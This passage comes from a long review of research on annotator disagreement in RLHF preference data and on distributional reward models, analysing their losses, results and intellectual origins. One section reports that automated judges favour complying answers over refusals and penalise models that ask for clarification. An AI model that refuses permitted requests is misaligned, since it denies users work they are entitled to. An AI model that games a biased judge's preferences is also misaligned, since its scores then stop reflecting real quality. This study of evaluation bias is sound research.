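| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38 | 44 |
| Format | A numbered list or a set of headings | 20 | 32 |
| Taste | Two nonsense-verse recipes for refried beans | 14 | 22 |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat at different technical levels | 10 | 10 |
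| Safety | Rejecting or describing physical punishment for pets | 16 | 0 |
| Capability | Declining to solve a garbled sum or guessing what it means | 4 | 4 |
| Complying or refusing | Refusing or discussing ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5 | 4 |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of objecting to a prejudiced question | 20 | 0 |
| Errors | False statements or broken output that annotators missed or judged differently | 14 | 24 |

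Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. They find that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear request influence over 75 per cent of cases. Their categories resemble the causes NLP researchers had already found, since an unclear request is a form of ambiguity and a dispute over length is a matter of taste.

The evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and answers, without asking the annotators. A large difference in length between two answers may not have decided anyone's vote, and someone who chose the shorter answer might choose the longer one next time. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes. Kappa, calculated on their full sets of labels, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

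### Ordinary reward models miss the disagreement

A Bradley–Terry model trained on every vote can in principle reproduce a 6–4 split. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models recognise disputed pairs in practice. They started from an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained some models on majority labels and others on every vote, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

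Training on every vote made the models less certain. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the Bradley–Terry model's average probability for its preferred answer fell from 0.79 to 0.67. On pairs that most annotators considered tied, it fell from 0.66 to 0.58. But the models still predicted similar score differences for pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and pairs where they agreed.

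Zhang and colleagues measured how well a model detects divergence using AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diverging pair a higher divergence score than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For ordinary reward models, they treated a small difference between the two answers' scores as a sign of divergence. These models, including two larger public ones, had AUROC values between 0.40 and 0.49. A small difference is a poor sign of divergence because it can also mean that everyone finds the answers equally good.

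### What changed in the loss

Zhang and colleagues' first alternative, Mean-Var (KL), predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, as DPL's mean-and-variance model does. It learns from annotators' votes to predict the share of annotators who would give each possible label, whereas DPL's loss uses only which answer won and so ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike.

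If D is answer A's utility minus answer B's, the model assumes that D follows a normal distribution with

mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

It then divides the possible values of D into labels. Values between −0.5 and 0.5 mean the annotator calls a tie, values from 0.5 to 1.5 mean she slightly prefers A, and values above 1.5 mean she significantly prefers A. The corresponding negative ranges apply to B. The annotators' votes serve as a soft label, and the training loss is the KL divergence between that label and the predicted probabilities.

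Suppose A and B have equal means. DPL's loss predicts a 50–50 split regardless of how much people disagree, but the new loss makes different predictions for different amounts of spread:

| Standard deviation of D | Tie | Slight preference for A or B | Significant preference for A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90% | 5% for each | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% for each | 23% for each |

A pair of answers that everyone finds equal therefore looks different from a pair that divides people. The fixed limits also provide a unit of measurement, which DPL lacks. For a single pair, the labels still don't show which answer has the wider spread.

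The other change restores ρ, the correlation in Thurstone's full law that DPL leaves out. During training, Zhang and colleagues estimate ρ as the share of annotators who called a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. If half the annotators call a tie, and the constant and both standard deviations are 1, then ρ is 0.5 and the standard deviation of D falls from 1.41 to 1.

Ties are an imperfect measure of the correlation between utilities. For the two versions of a controversial joke described earlier, almost no annotators would call a tie, so the estimate of ρ would be close to zero even though the utilities are highly correlated.

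The second alternative, for HelpSteer2 only, is a standard soft-label classifier, also trained with KL divergence, that predicts what share of annotators would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. To find divisive answers, it multiplies the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s. The result is 0.16 if it predicts that 40 per cent of annotators would give a 1 and 40 per cent a 5, and zero if it predicts that all of them would give a 3.

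The table compares these models with DPL's original loss. Accuracy is the percentage of annotators' choices that the model predicts correctly. Because the test includes the votes of people who disagreed, even a perfect model could not reach 100 per cent.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy (%) | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy (%) | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3 | 0.46 | 68.3 | 0.48 |
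| Bradley–Terry, every vote | 64.8 | 0.44 | 67.8 | 0.49 |
| DPL's original loss | 53.3 | 0.55 | 57.4 | 0.57 |
| Mean-Var (KL) | 66.4 | 0.62 | 68.4 | 0.58 |
| Classifier | – | – | 65.9 | 0.65 |

DPL's original loss detected divergence slightly better than chance but predicted poorly which answer people preferred. Mean-Var (KL) matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy and detected divergence better, but its advantage over DPL's loss on HelpSteer2 was only 0.01, which could easily be due to chance with 500 test pairs. The classifier was the best detector, but even its score of 0.65 means it would rank an agreed pair as more divisive than a diverging one 35 per cent of the time.

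The main comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each change. Mean-Var (KL) adds the correlation, but it also learns from ties and preference strength, which neither DPL's loss nor Bradley–Terry uses. These richer labels might account for most of the gain.

### Disagreement in chatbot evaluations

Many developers use a language model to judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge picked a winner in 73.8 per cent of MultiPref pairs on which annotators disagreed and 73.1 per cent of those on which they agreed. When annotators disagreed about whether a chatbot should refuse a request, the judge chose the answer that complied 68 per cent of the time and the refusal 18 per cent. A chatbot with a cautious policy can therefore score lower for answers that some people prefer.

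The researchers used their classifier to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. They ran it on answers from five leading models and read the 50 prompts with the highest average divisiveness. In 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and WildBench's automated judge preferred the complying answer every time. Another eight prompts were unclear. In six of these, a model asked the user for clarification, and that model lost in five of the six.

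Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general tests of ability because an automated judge that always picks one response as better cannot score them fairly. Basile, Fell and colleagues had criticised this practice in 2021. A test that compared predictions with the full distribution of votes could still use these prompts.

### How disagreement changes the trained model

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues studied how annotator disagreement affects trained language models. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 different answers, and they gave different scores in 85 per cent of cases.

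The researchers trained seven language models of different designs, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a language model using preferences without training a separate reward model. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers, and its judgements matched those of human experts 85 per cent of the time.

Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, and 0.046 higher for models trained on ratings from White rather than Black participants. A likely explanation is that conservative and Black participants had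 already rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings changed the models less. These differences are averages, and members of the same group often disagreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 in each group.

How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference than which group they chose. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and measured how much toxicity fell compared with an untrained model.

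| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information that majority voting discards. Their experiment supports using everyone's ratings, but gives little reason to think that a model must represent their spread. Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every one, and an average does not preserve disagreement.

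The methods also differed in how much training data they provided. Keeping every rating yielded 5,475, about three times as many as keeping one per answer. Requiring full agreement left only about 15 per cent of the answers, which could explain much of that method's poor result. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by a single standard of toxicity, so the scores measure which models became less toxic by that standard, but not which ones served people with different standards.

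### Whether annotators have a preference to record

Some researchers think developers should preserve differences between people even if doing so doesn't improve a model's accuracy. Sorensen and colleagues point out that many modern societies consider it good in itself to accept competing values. This argument depends on the recorded disagreements reflecting real differences between people.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that annotators' answers always reflect real preferences. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, a response that survey researchers call a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to RLHF and distinguish four kinds of response.

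| Kind of response | Example from PRISM | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the annotator has no preference | The same reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 from one person | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference: she forms a view on the spot | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask a better question and interpret with caution |
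| Measurement artefact: she misreads the task or doesn't pay attention | An answer that only repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference: she has a real attitude, perhaps not yet fully formed | Agreement with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Train on it and use pluralistic methods |

They accept that an annotator who chooses A over B 75 per cent of the time may have a real but weak preference, and that training on such votes can be reasonable. They are concerned about answers that reflect no preference, or that change with details such as wording.

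The researchers examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a person had scored the same answer from the same model at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. These shares don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the sample contained only inconsistent scores. The researchers also based their classifications partly on content, counting inconsistent scores for simple greetings as non-attitudes because they reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. The rest of the conversation may also have influenced some scores.

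Their estimates of overall inconsistency vary widely. The main figure for PRISM is 19.9 per cent: 136 of 683 similar pairs had scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical answers, so in the other 71 the annotator may have been reacting to a difference in the text. An appendix gives 54.9 per cent at the same similarity threshold, based on 43,933 pairs.

The evidence on wording comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it that a single researcher had judged equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a person's ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But annotators rated one version of that request 15 points higher than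 the other on average, so many of them may have seen a real difference.

### The figure of 18.6 per cent

Ghafouri and colleagues claim in their abstract that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This result comes from their PluriHarms analysis, but the underlying evidence is weaker than the figure suggests.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and theme, they calculated

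inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance in random groups of her ratings

They then repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote on whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the cut-off. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the result for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The appendix that reports these counts does not show how they lead to 18.6 per cent.

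The ratio is also a doubtful measure of inconsistency, because it compares ratings of different prompts. An annotator might rate five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from harmless to dangerous. Her ratio could be high even if she would give the same ratings again. An annotator who gave all five a 90 without reading them would appear perfectly consistent, as long as her ratings varied on other themes.

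Annotators with lower ratios rated prompts an average of 13.2 points more harmful. This figure is the gap between the two halves of the group, although Ghafouri and colleagues describe it in their abstract as a shift caused by filtering. They argue that inconsistency makes judgments more permissive. Permissive annotators may instead make finer distinctions within a theme, in which case filtering would remove a real point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

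At most, the simulation shows that majority labels can depend on which annotators a developer keeps, as jury learning had already shown for toxic comments. The 18.6 per cent figure does not estimate how many harm labels are wrong.

### Disagreement about the question

Annotators may also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues' annotators might have taken "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Two people with the same tastes could then vote differently, even if each voted consistently. The remedy in that case is to clarify the question rather than personalise the model.

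Coyne finds a similar problem in RLHF instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to check that answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, but did not say whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suggests that such vagueness may partly explain the low agreement in many RLHF projects, and recommends separating the qualities that annotators judge and deciding, for each one, whether annotators should apply the developers' judgment, provide evidence or represent the public.

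The annotators' role also affects what developers should do with split votes. If annotators are applying the developers' standards, Coyne thinks a single yes or no is usually enough. If they provide evidence of what a community thinks, developers need the share of people who hold each view. If they represent the public, developers need a fair way to settle the dispute, and majority rule is one option. Removing inconsistent annotators is easiest to justify when there is a fact to establish, and harder when the annotators' authority comes from being a representative sample, since the public also includes people who are unsure.

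Forcing annotators to choose between two answers can make them appear to disagree when they don't. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. The answer 1957 refers to the independence of the Federation of Malaya, while 1963 refers to the formation of Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. Annotators who accept both answers might still choose differently if they have to pick one.

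Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge each answer separately as acceptable or unacceptable. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged three answers. At least two answers had majority support for 85 of the prompts (79 per cent). The researchers call this support "hidden consensus" because choosing only the most accepted answer would discard the others.

The 79 per cent figure shows that participants were willing to accept several answers, but not that they agreed on which ones. Participants accepted 65 per cent of all answers. If each judgment were random and independent, with that same chance of acceptance, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have two or more answers with majority support. The comparison of winners depends partly on how ties are broken. The second answer received more approvals overall than the first (220 against 212) but won fewer prompts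 (36 against 57).

### Separating views from errors

Asking an annotator the same question again is the most direct way to find out whether her view is stable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of items, with at least 20 others in between so that people are less likely to remember their earlier answers. They estimate that 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator are enough to measure consistency. Repeating 5 per cent of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

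Repeated ratings also make it possible to estimate the two parts of disagreement described earlier, wavering within individuals and differences between them. If random slips on the two occasions are independent, then

variance from wavering = ½ × average squared difference between a person's two ratings

variance from stable differences = total variance − variance from wavering

Suppose the ratings of an answer on a 100-point scale have a variance of 400, and the average squared difference between two ratings by the same person is 200. Inconsistency within each person then accounts for 100 of the variance, and stable differences between people account for 300. A distributional reward model that predicts only the total of 400 would not separate the two. Zhang and colleagues compared different people's votes but not repeated votes by the same person, so their results don't establish which part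 their models learned to predict.

Other tests change something that should not affect an annotator's choice. If her choice changes when the two answers swap places, their order may be influencing her. If it changes when a request is reworded, she may be reacting to the phrasing, although researchers must first check that the versions mean the same thing. Researchers can also compare her answers to different questions about the same value, such as privacy. These tests cannot detect an annotator who consistently interprets "helpful" in an unusual way.

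Written reasons can help with this problem. Chua and colleagues asked participants to briefly justify every rating and found that some of the discarded answers made sense from a local, practical or cultural point of view. A reason can show that an annotator understood the question differently or overlooked an obvious error. But someone who forms a judgment on the spot can also invent a reason for it, so written reasons work best when annotators are also asked the same question more than once.

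## Evidence of influence: citations, authors, data and methods

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how many annotators would choose each label, a type of target called a soft label that NLP researchers had used for years. They may have taken the idea from NLP or developed it separately. The papers' reference lists, authors, data and stated aims give some evidence of where distributional reward models came from.

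### What would show descent

The clearest evidence of influence would be a citation that credits an NLP paper for a borrowed method, such as the loss used to train a reward model. Reused data is nearly as good, since developers who train on ChaosNLI, the inference dataset with 100 labels per item, must know about it. A shared author shows that at least one person knew both lines of work, though not that one influenced the other. A stated motive also helps, but researchers usually write their introductions after they know how the project turned out, so it may not be what prompted the work.

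A passing citation is weaker evidence of influence, since researchers may find a paper after finishing their own work or cite it because a reviewer asked them to. A third party's later description of two lines of work as related is weaker still. A paper from 2025 can show that reward modelling and disagreement research were connected by then, but not how Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell came to propose DPL in December 2023.

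### What the papers cite

Reward-model researchers could also have drawn on distributional reinforcement learning. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent estimates the average total reward an action will bring. In 2017, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos proposed estimating the whole distribution of that reward, which distinguishes a guaranteed reward of 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10.

The table covers four papers on distributional reward models and the 2024 paper by Sorensen and colleagues that distinguished three kinds of pluralism. The entries for the Sorensen paper come from its main text.

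| Paper | Annotator disagreement in NLP | Multi-principal research from before DPL | Social choice and voting | Distributional reinforcement learning | Authors' own earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues (DPL) | Two papers, both from 2023 | One paper | Seven works | None | Human irrationality, misaligned objectives, assistance games |
| Li and colleagues (DPRM) | None | None | None | One paper, for future work | None cited |
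| Sorensen and colleagues | Jury learning and at least two other papers | Bakker and colleagues' consensus system | At least two works | None | Jury learning, human values |
| Dorka (QRM) | None | None | None | Four papers | Distributional reinforcement learning |
| Zhang and colleagues | Thirteen papers | None | One book, through an NLP paper | None | Toxic language, social norms, ambiguity, annotation design |

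The four reward-model papers draw on very different research, so they probably don't share a single origin. Only Zhang and colleagues cite disagreement research at any length, and only Dorka gives distributional reinforcement learning a substantial role. Li and colleagues' 34 references are mostly about language models, RLHF and the mathematics of optimal transport.

### The case for descent from NLP

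Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence for this case. Their section on annotator disagreement in NLP goes back to Poesio and Artstein's 2005 work on ambiguous pronouns and includes Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's study of textual inference, Basile and colleagues' call to consider disagreement in evaluation, and the first Learning with Disagreements competition. Zhang and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first study of diverging preferences in general human preference data, and they present the NLP papers as studies of disagreement in other domains.

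Several of Zhang's co-authors already knew from their own research that annotators disagree. Yejin Choi co-wrote *Annotators with Attitudes*, the 2022 study of how annotators' beliefs affect their toxicity judgments. She and Jena Hwang also co-wrote a 2020 paper on social and moral norms, which Zhang and colleagues cite on differences between people's judgments. Valentina Pyatkin led a 2023 study of how the design of a crowdsourcing task biases annotators' answers about the links between sentences.

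The influence is easiest to see in the questions Zhang and colleagues asked. They examined several people's votes on the same item, sorted the causes of disagreement and tested whether a model could recognise disputed items, all of which NLP researchers had already done for other tasks. Zhang and colleagues cite, for example, Jiang and de Marneffe's 2022 list of causes of disagreement in textual inference, but they do not say that they adapted their own list from it.

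The evidence that they adopted an NLP method is weaker. They train with KL divergence against the annotators' votes, a standard way to learn soft labels, but cite no source for the choice. They evaluate their models on accuracy and on how well they detect disputed pairs, not with the soft measures that the Learning with Disagreements competitions used. Their clearest borrowing is the model's mean and standard deviation, which come from another reward-model paper. They use that paper's method, DPL, as a baseline and list the changes they made to it.

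Zhang and colleagues also left out much of what NLP researchers had developed since 2021. They do not cite jury learning or Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' model, which has a separate output for each annotator. They predicted only the spread of judgments across the group, although MultiPref might have supported a model of individual annotators. Its 189 annotators each labelled about 225 examples on average, whereas most of jury learning's annotators labelled about 20 comments each.

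The main weakness of this case is timing. Zhang and colleagues built on existing distributional reward models, so their NLP background can't explain where the first ones came from. Evidence for that has to come from DPL, and there is little of it. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention annotator disagreement in one clause of a paper with 52 references. The clause cites Fleisig, Abebe and Klein's 2023 system for predicting the views of targeted groups, and a 2023 paper by Baumler and colleagues on choosing which examples need more than one annotator. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't mention Aroyo and Welty, Plank, Uma, Mostafazadeh Davani or Gordon.

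They cite RLHF work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that annotators differ. That work reported low agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, which they call "intra-annotator disagreement", although the term would mean one person giving inconsistent judgments. A developer of reward models could learn about disagreement from such figures without reading any perspectivist research.

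The choice of data also suggests that disagreement research had little direct influence on these reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL on labels collected under two different objectives. They did not compare its predictions with many people's judgments of the same answer, which would be the obvious test for a model descended from disagreement research. They had a practical reason, since HH-RLHF contains the comparisons that DPL needs, whereas most disagreement datasets contain labels for single items. Still, none of the models in the four reward-model papers was trained on a dataset from NLP disagreement research.

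Siththaranjan and colleagues may have known more than their reference list shows. They cite Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, who discuss earlier findings on how majority labels can misrepresent minority groups, so anyone who read that paper closely would have seen the main argument for keeping disagreement. But they cite it as one of several existing approaches and do not credit it with the idea for DPL.

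### Jury learning and pluralistic alignment

The work of Sorensen and colleagues is a better-documented link between NLP disagreement research and AI alignment. Mitchell Gordon, the first author of *Jury Learning*, was one of their co-authors, and they adopted that paper's central idea in what they call a jury-pluralistic benchmark.

Such a benchmark scores each answer separately for every member of a chosen jury and combines the scores with a welfare function.

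Sorensen and colleagues suggest either training a separate preference model for each juror, citing Gordon and colleagues, or estimating a juror's view from a written statement, citing Bakker and colleagues. They also take their main family of welfare functions from Bakker and colleagues. One alternative they describe counts only the jurors whose scores pass a threshold. If three jurors score one answer 9, 9 and 2 and another 6, 6 and 6, the first has the higher average, but with a threshold of 5 the second satisfies all three jurors and the first only two.

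This acknowledged method and shared author are the strongest evidence of descent in any of the five papers. However, the method is for evaluating language models by the views of particular people, and Sorensen and colleagues did not train a distributional reward model. The jury idea fits later models of individual annotators, such as Freedman's voting system, better than it fits DPL.

Sorensen and colleagues also connect DPL directly with disagreement research. They object that fitting a model to the average preference treats human variation "as noise instead of signal", and cite both DPL and the 2023 paper by Aroyo and colleagues on safety judgments. Their paper appeared in February 2024, only two months after DPL, so researchers noticed the resemblance quickly. The resemblance does not show that DPL came from disagreement research. Sorensen and colleagues already knew the NLP work when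 they made the connection, and Siththaranjan and colleagues had not made it themselves.

The idea of pluralism did reach reward modelling from this paper. *Diverging Preferences* cites the paper in its opening sentence as the source of the goal of pluralistic alignment, and Choi was an author of both. Some pluralism researchers also took up annotator disagreement. Sorensen and Choi won the third Learning with Disagreements competition in 2025.

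Some tools that the pluralism paper shares with annotator disagreement research came from elsewhere. Sorensen and colleagues recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence for comparing a chatbot's answers with a population's, citing studies that compared language models with public opinion surveys. NLP researchers used the same measure for soft labels, but it is so common that its use in both fields is poor evidence of contact between them.

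### The case for descent from AI safety research

The DPL paper is linked to AI safety research through Hadfield-Menell, one of its authors, who also co-wrote the first *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* paper in 2020. That paper studied a robot that learns from several people with different aims. DPL deals with a similar situation, in which one reward model learns from many annotators. Both papers warn that people may misreport their preferences to influence what a system learns.

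Siththaranjan and colleagues say little about this connection in the DPL paper. They cite the 2020 paper once, in a list of work that relates reward learning to economics, as a source on mechanism design, the study of rules that give people suitable incentives. When they discuss misreporting, they instead cite Michael Dummett's 1998 article on manipulation of the Borda count. They do not cite *ARCHES*, Critch and Krueger's agenda for research on several people delegating to AI systems.

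The methods also differ. Fickinger and colleagues use probability distributions to describe a robot's uncertainty about one person, while DPL uses them to describe how utility varies with hidden context. Hadfield-Menell may have introduced the DPL project to the problem of several people having different aims, but the 2020 paper does not contain DPL's solution.

A broader version of the case is more convincing. Safety researchers had long studied how a system can learn what people want from behaviour that reflects it imperfectly. Siththaranjan and colleagues group four such difficulties under the term "hidden context", and their earlier work covers most of them.

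Laidlaw and Stuart Russell had written about human decisions under uncertainty, and Russell had also co-written the 2020 assistance games paper. In 2022, Laidlaw and Anca Dragan published *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, which represents a person's systematic mistakes with a distribution over possible ways of behaving. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had studied what happens when an AI system pursues an incomplete version of people's objectives. Hidden context brings these subjects together, and annotator disagreement is one of its four cases.

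Other signs of a safety motive fit this account. The DPL paper opens with the claim that encoding human values is essential to making interactive learning systems safe, and its main practical test is about jailbreaks. Siththaranjan and colleagues also acknowledge a fellowship for Laidlaw from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, and one for Hadfield-Menell from Schmidt Sciences. This funding is weak evidence of motive, because a fellowship supports a researcher and need not shape any particular paper.

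There is little evidence of influence beyond DPL. Li and colleagues, Dorka, and Zhang and colleagues all cite safety-related RLHF papers, which is hard to avoid in this field, but none of them cites earlier multi-principal research. If that research influenced their reward models, it probably did so through DPL or other work on pluralistic alignment.

### The case for independent invention

Researchers could arrive at a distributional reward model without citing either tradition, as Li and colleagues did with DPRM. Their paper appeared in February 2024, two months after DPL, and does not mention DPL. Its references include no work on annotator disagreement, social choice or multi-principal systems.

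Li and colleagues give commercial reasons for their work. They note that chatbot companies collect feedback from many users, who may judge the same answer differently, and argue that using this feedback well would improve the product. They include OpenAI's feedback form as an example in an appendix, and say in a footnote that they are looking for business partners to test DPRM. Like the perspectivists before them, they complain that existing datasets rely on one annotator's view of each answer, but their complaint stems from the needs of a company with many users.

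Li and colleagues also built a soft label without using the term. They represent each user's opinion as a list with a 1 for the chosen category and a 0 for each of the other five, then average the lists to get the share of users in each category. They compare the resulting task to text classification. When they discuss making these targets less certain, they cite label smoothing, a technique from computer vision that moves a little probability from the correct class to the others. A smoothed label looks like a soft label, but its small probabilities come from a fixed rule rather than from people's votes.

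The reward-model paper's optimal-transport loss also resembles the Wasserstein distance that the third Learning with Disagreements competition used for rating scales in 2025. The paper came first, but the competition's organisers may never have seen it, since the distance is a standard tool for comparing distributions over ordered values.

DPL could also have grown out of its authors' own argument, without any idea from NLP. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons, unlike regression on reported utilities, cannot always recover average utility. They conclude that developers first need to detect where missing information matters. Regression already has a measure for that, r², and adapting it requires a mean and a variance for each answer.

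The methods needed for these reward models were also widely available. The mean-and-variance formula had existed in psychology since 1927, and neural networks that output a distribution were not new. Someone with a Bradley–Terry model who wanted to measure conflicting votes would have had few simpler options than adding a variance.

This account is hard to confirm because a missing citation doesn't prove that an author was unaware of a work. Li and colleagues could have heard of DPL or soft labels without citing them. Papers also tend to present a neater line of reasoning than their authors followed, so the argument in the DPL paper may not match the order in which the ideas occurred. Even if DPRM was invented independently, that shows only that independent invention was possible, and DPL could still have had a different history.

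Siththaranjan and colleagues and Li and colleagues also worked independently only in a narrow sense, since both started from the Bradley–Terry model, the same RLHF papers and the same Anthropic dataset. That dataset records only one choice for each pair of answers, so it does not show how much other people would disagree. Two teams with the same incomplete data might well look for a similar way to represent the missing disagreement.

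### Social choice and distributional reinforcement learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues cite more research on social choice than on annotator disagreement, with seven works on voting or collective decisions. These include a 2005 paper by Conitzer and Sandholm that treats voting rules as statistical estimates, and two 2023 papers that apply social choice to AI. This literature gave them a name and known properties for the ranking that a reward model learns, which helped them interpret their theorem.

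Social choice had less influence on DPL's predicted distributions. A voting rule usually turns many preferences into one ranking or one winner, while DPL is meant to show how much the preferences vary. Social choice is a more likely source for the pairwise-calibrated ensembles of 2025. Halpern and Micha, who helped propose them, also co-wrote *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and each function in an ensemble acts much like a voter.

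Distributional reinforcement learning is the best-supported source for QRM. Dorka cites a 2017 paper by Bellemare and colleagues, a 2018 paper by Dabney and colleagues that used quantile regression to predict an agent's future rewards, and his own 2022 work in the same area. QRM applies quantile regression to reward models, so both its method and its author link it to this field. Quantile regression is an older statistical technique, for which Dorka cites a 2005 textbook by Roger Koenker.

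This background also affects how Dorka describes disagreement. He distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which better data or models can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the system itself, and he classes QRM's distributions as aleatoric. A perspectivist would want to know who gave the conflicting answers and why, whereas someone trained in distributional reinforcement learning can see the same conflict as being like an agent's uncertain reward, which varies between attempts and needs no further explanation.

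Dorka already knew of both DPL and DPRM, so QRM is not evidence of where the first distributional reward models came from. The evidence that distributional reinforcement learning influenced those earlier models is ambiguous. DPL's categorical version assigns probabilities to evenly spaced values, as Bellemare and colleagues' 2017 algorithm did, and the two methods have similar names. But Siththaranjan and colleagues cite no work on distributional reinforcement learning in the DPL paper. In the DPRM paper, Li and colleagues mention the 2017 work only in an appendix, where they suggest training a chatbot on the predicted distribution in future instead of reducing it to one number.

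### How far citations can be trusted

A paper can cite relevant work and still describe it misleadingly. Dorka writes that DPL and DPRM both learn only from preference data, by making the preferred answer more likely to rank higher. This is true of DPL, but Li and colleagues train DPRM on the shares of people in six categories. A reader who relied on Dorka's summary would think the two designs were more similar than they are, and might mistake DPRM for a variation on DPL.

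Counting citations has a similar problem, because a count doesn't show why each paper was cited. Of the thirteen NLP papers that Zhang and colleagues cite, some supplied a question and others only show that a topic has a history. DPL's single citation of the assistance games paper may matter more than several of these, because the two papers share an author, or it may be a routine reference to a colleague's earlier work.

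Influence can also leave no citation. Researchers hear talks, read drafts and share offices, and they can easily pick up a general idea such as "people disagree, so predict a distribution" without remembering where. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, for example, that annotators who interpret the same instructions differently may in effect be labelling for different objectives. Röttger and colleagues had raised much the same concern in NLP two years earlier. The DPL paper gives no source for the point, which its authors could have learned from someone in NLP or noticed while working with preference data.

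Early drafts, reviewers' comments and the authors' recollections could help to settle such cases. They would be most useful for DPL, because it came first and its references to disagreement research are brief. If a draft from before the theorem already proposed to predict the spread of annotators' judgments, the case that DPL descends from NLP research would be much stronger. If the two NLP papers were added to the reference list only after the experiments were finished, that case would lose most of its support from the published text.
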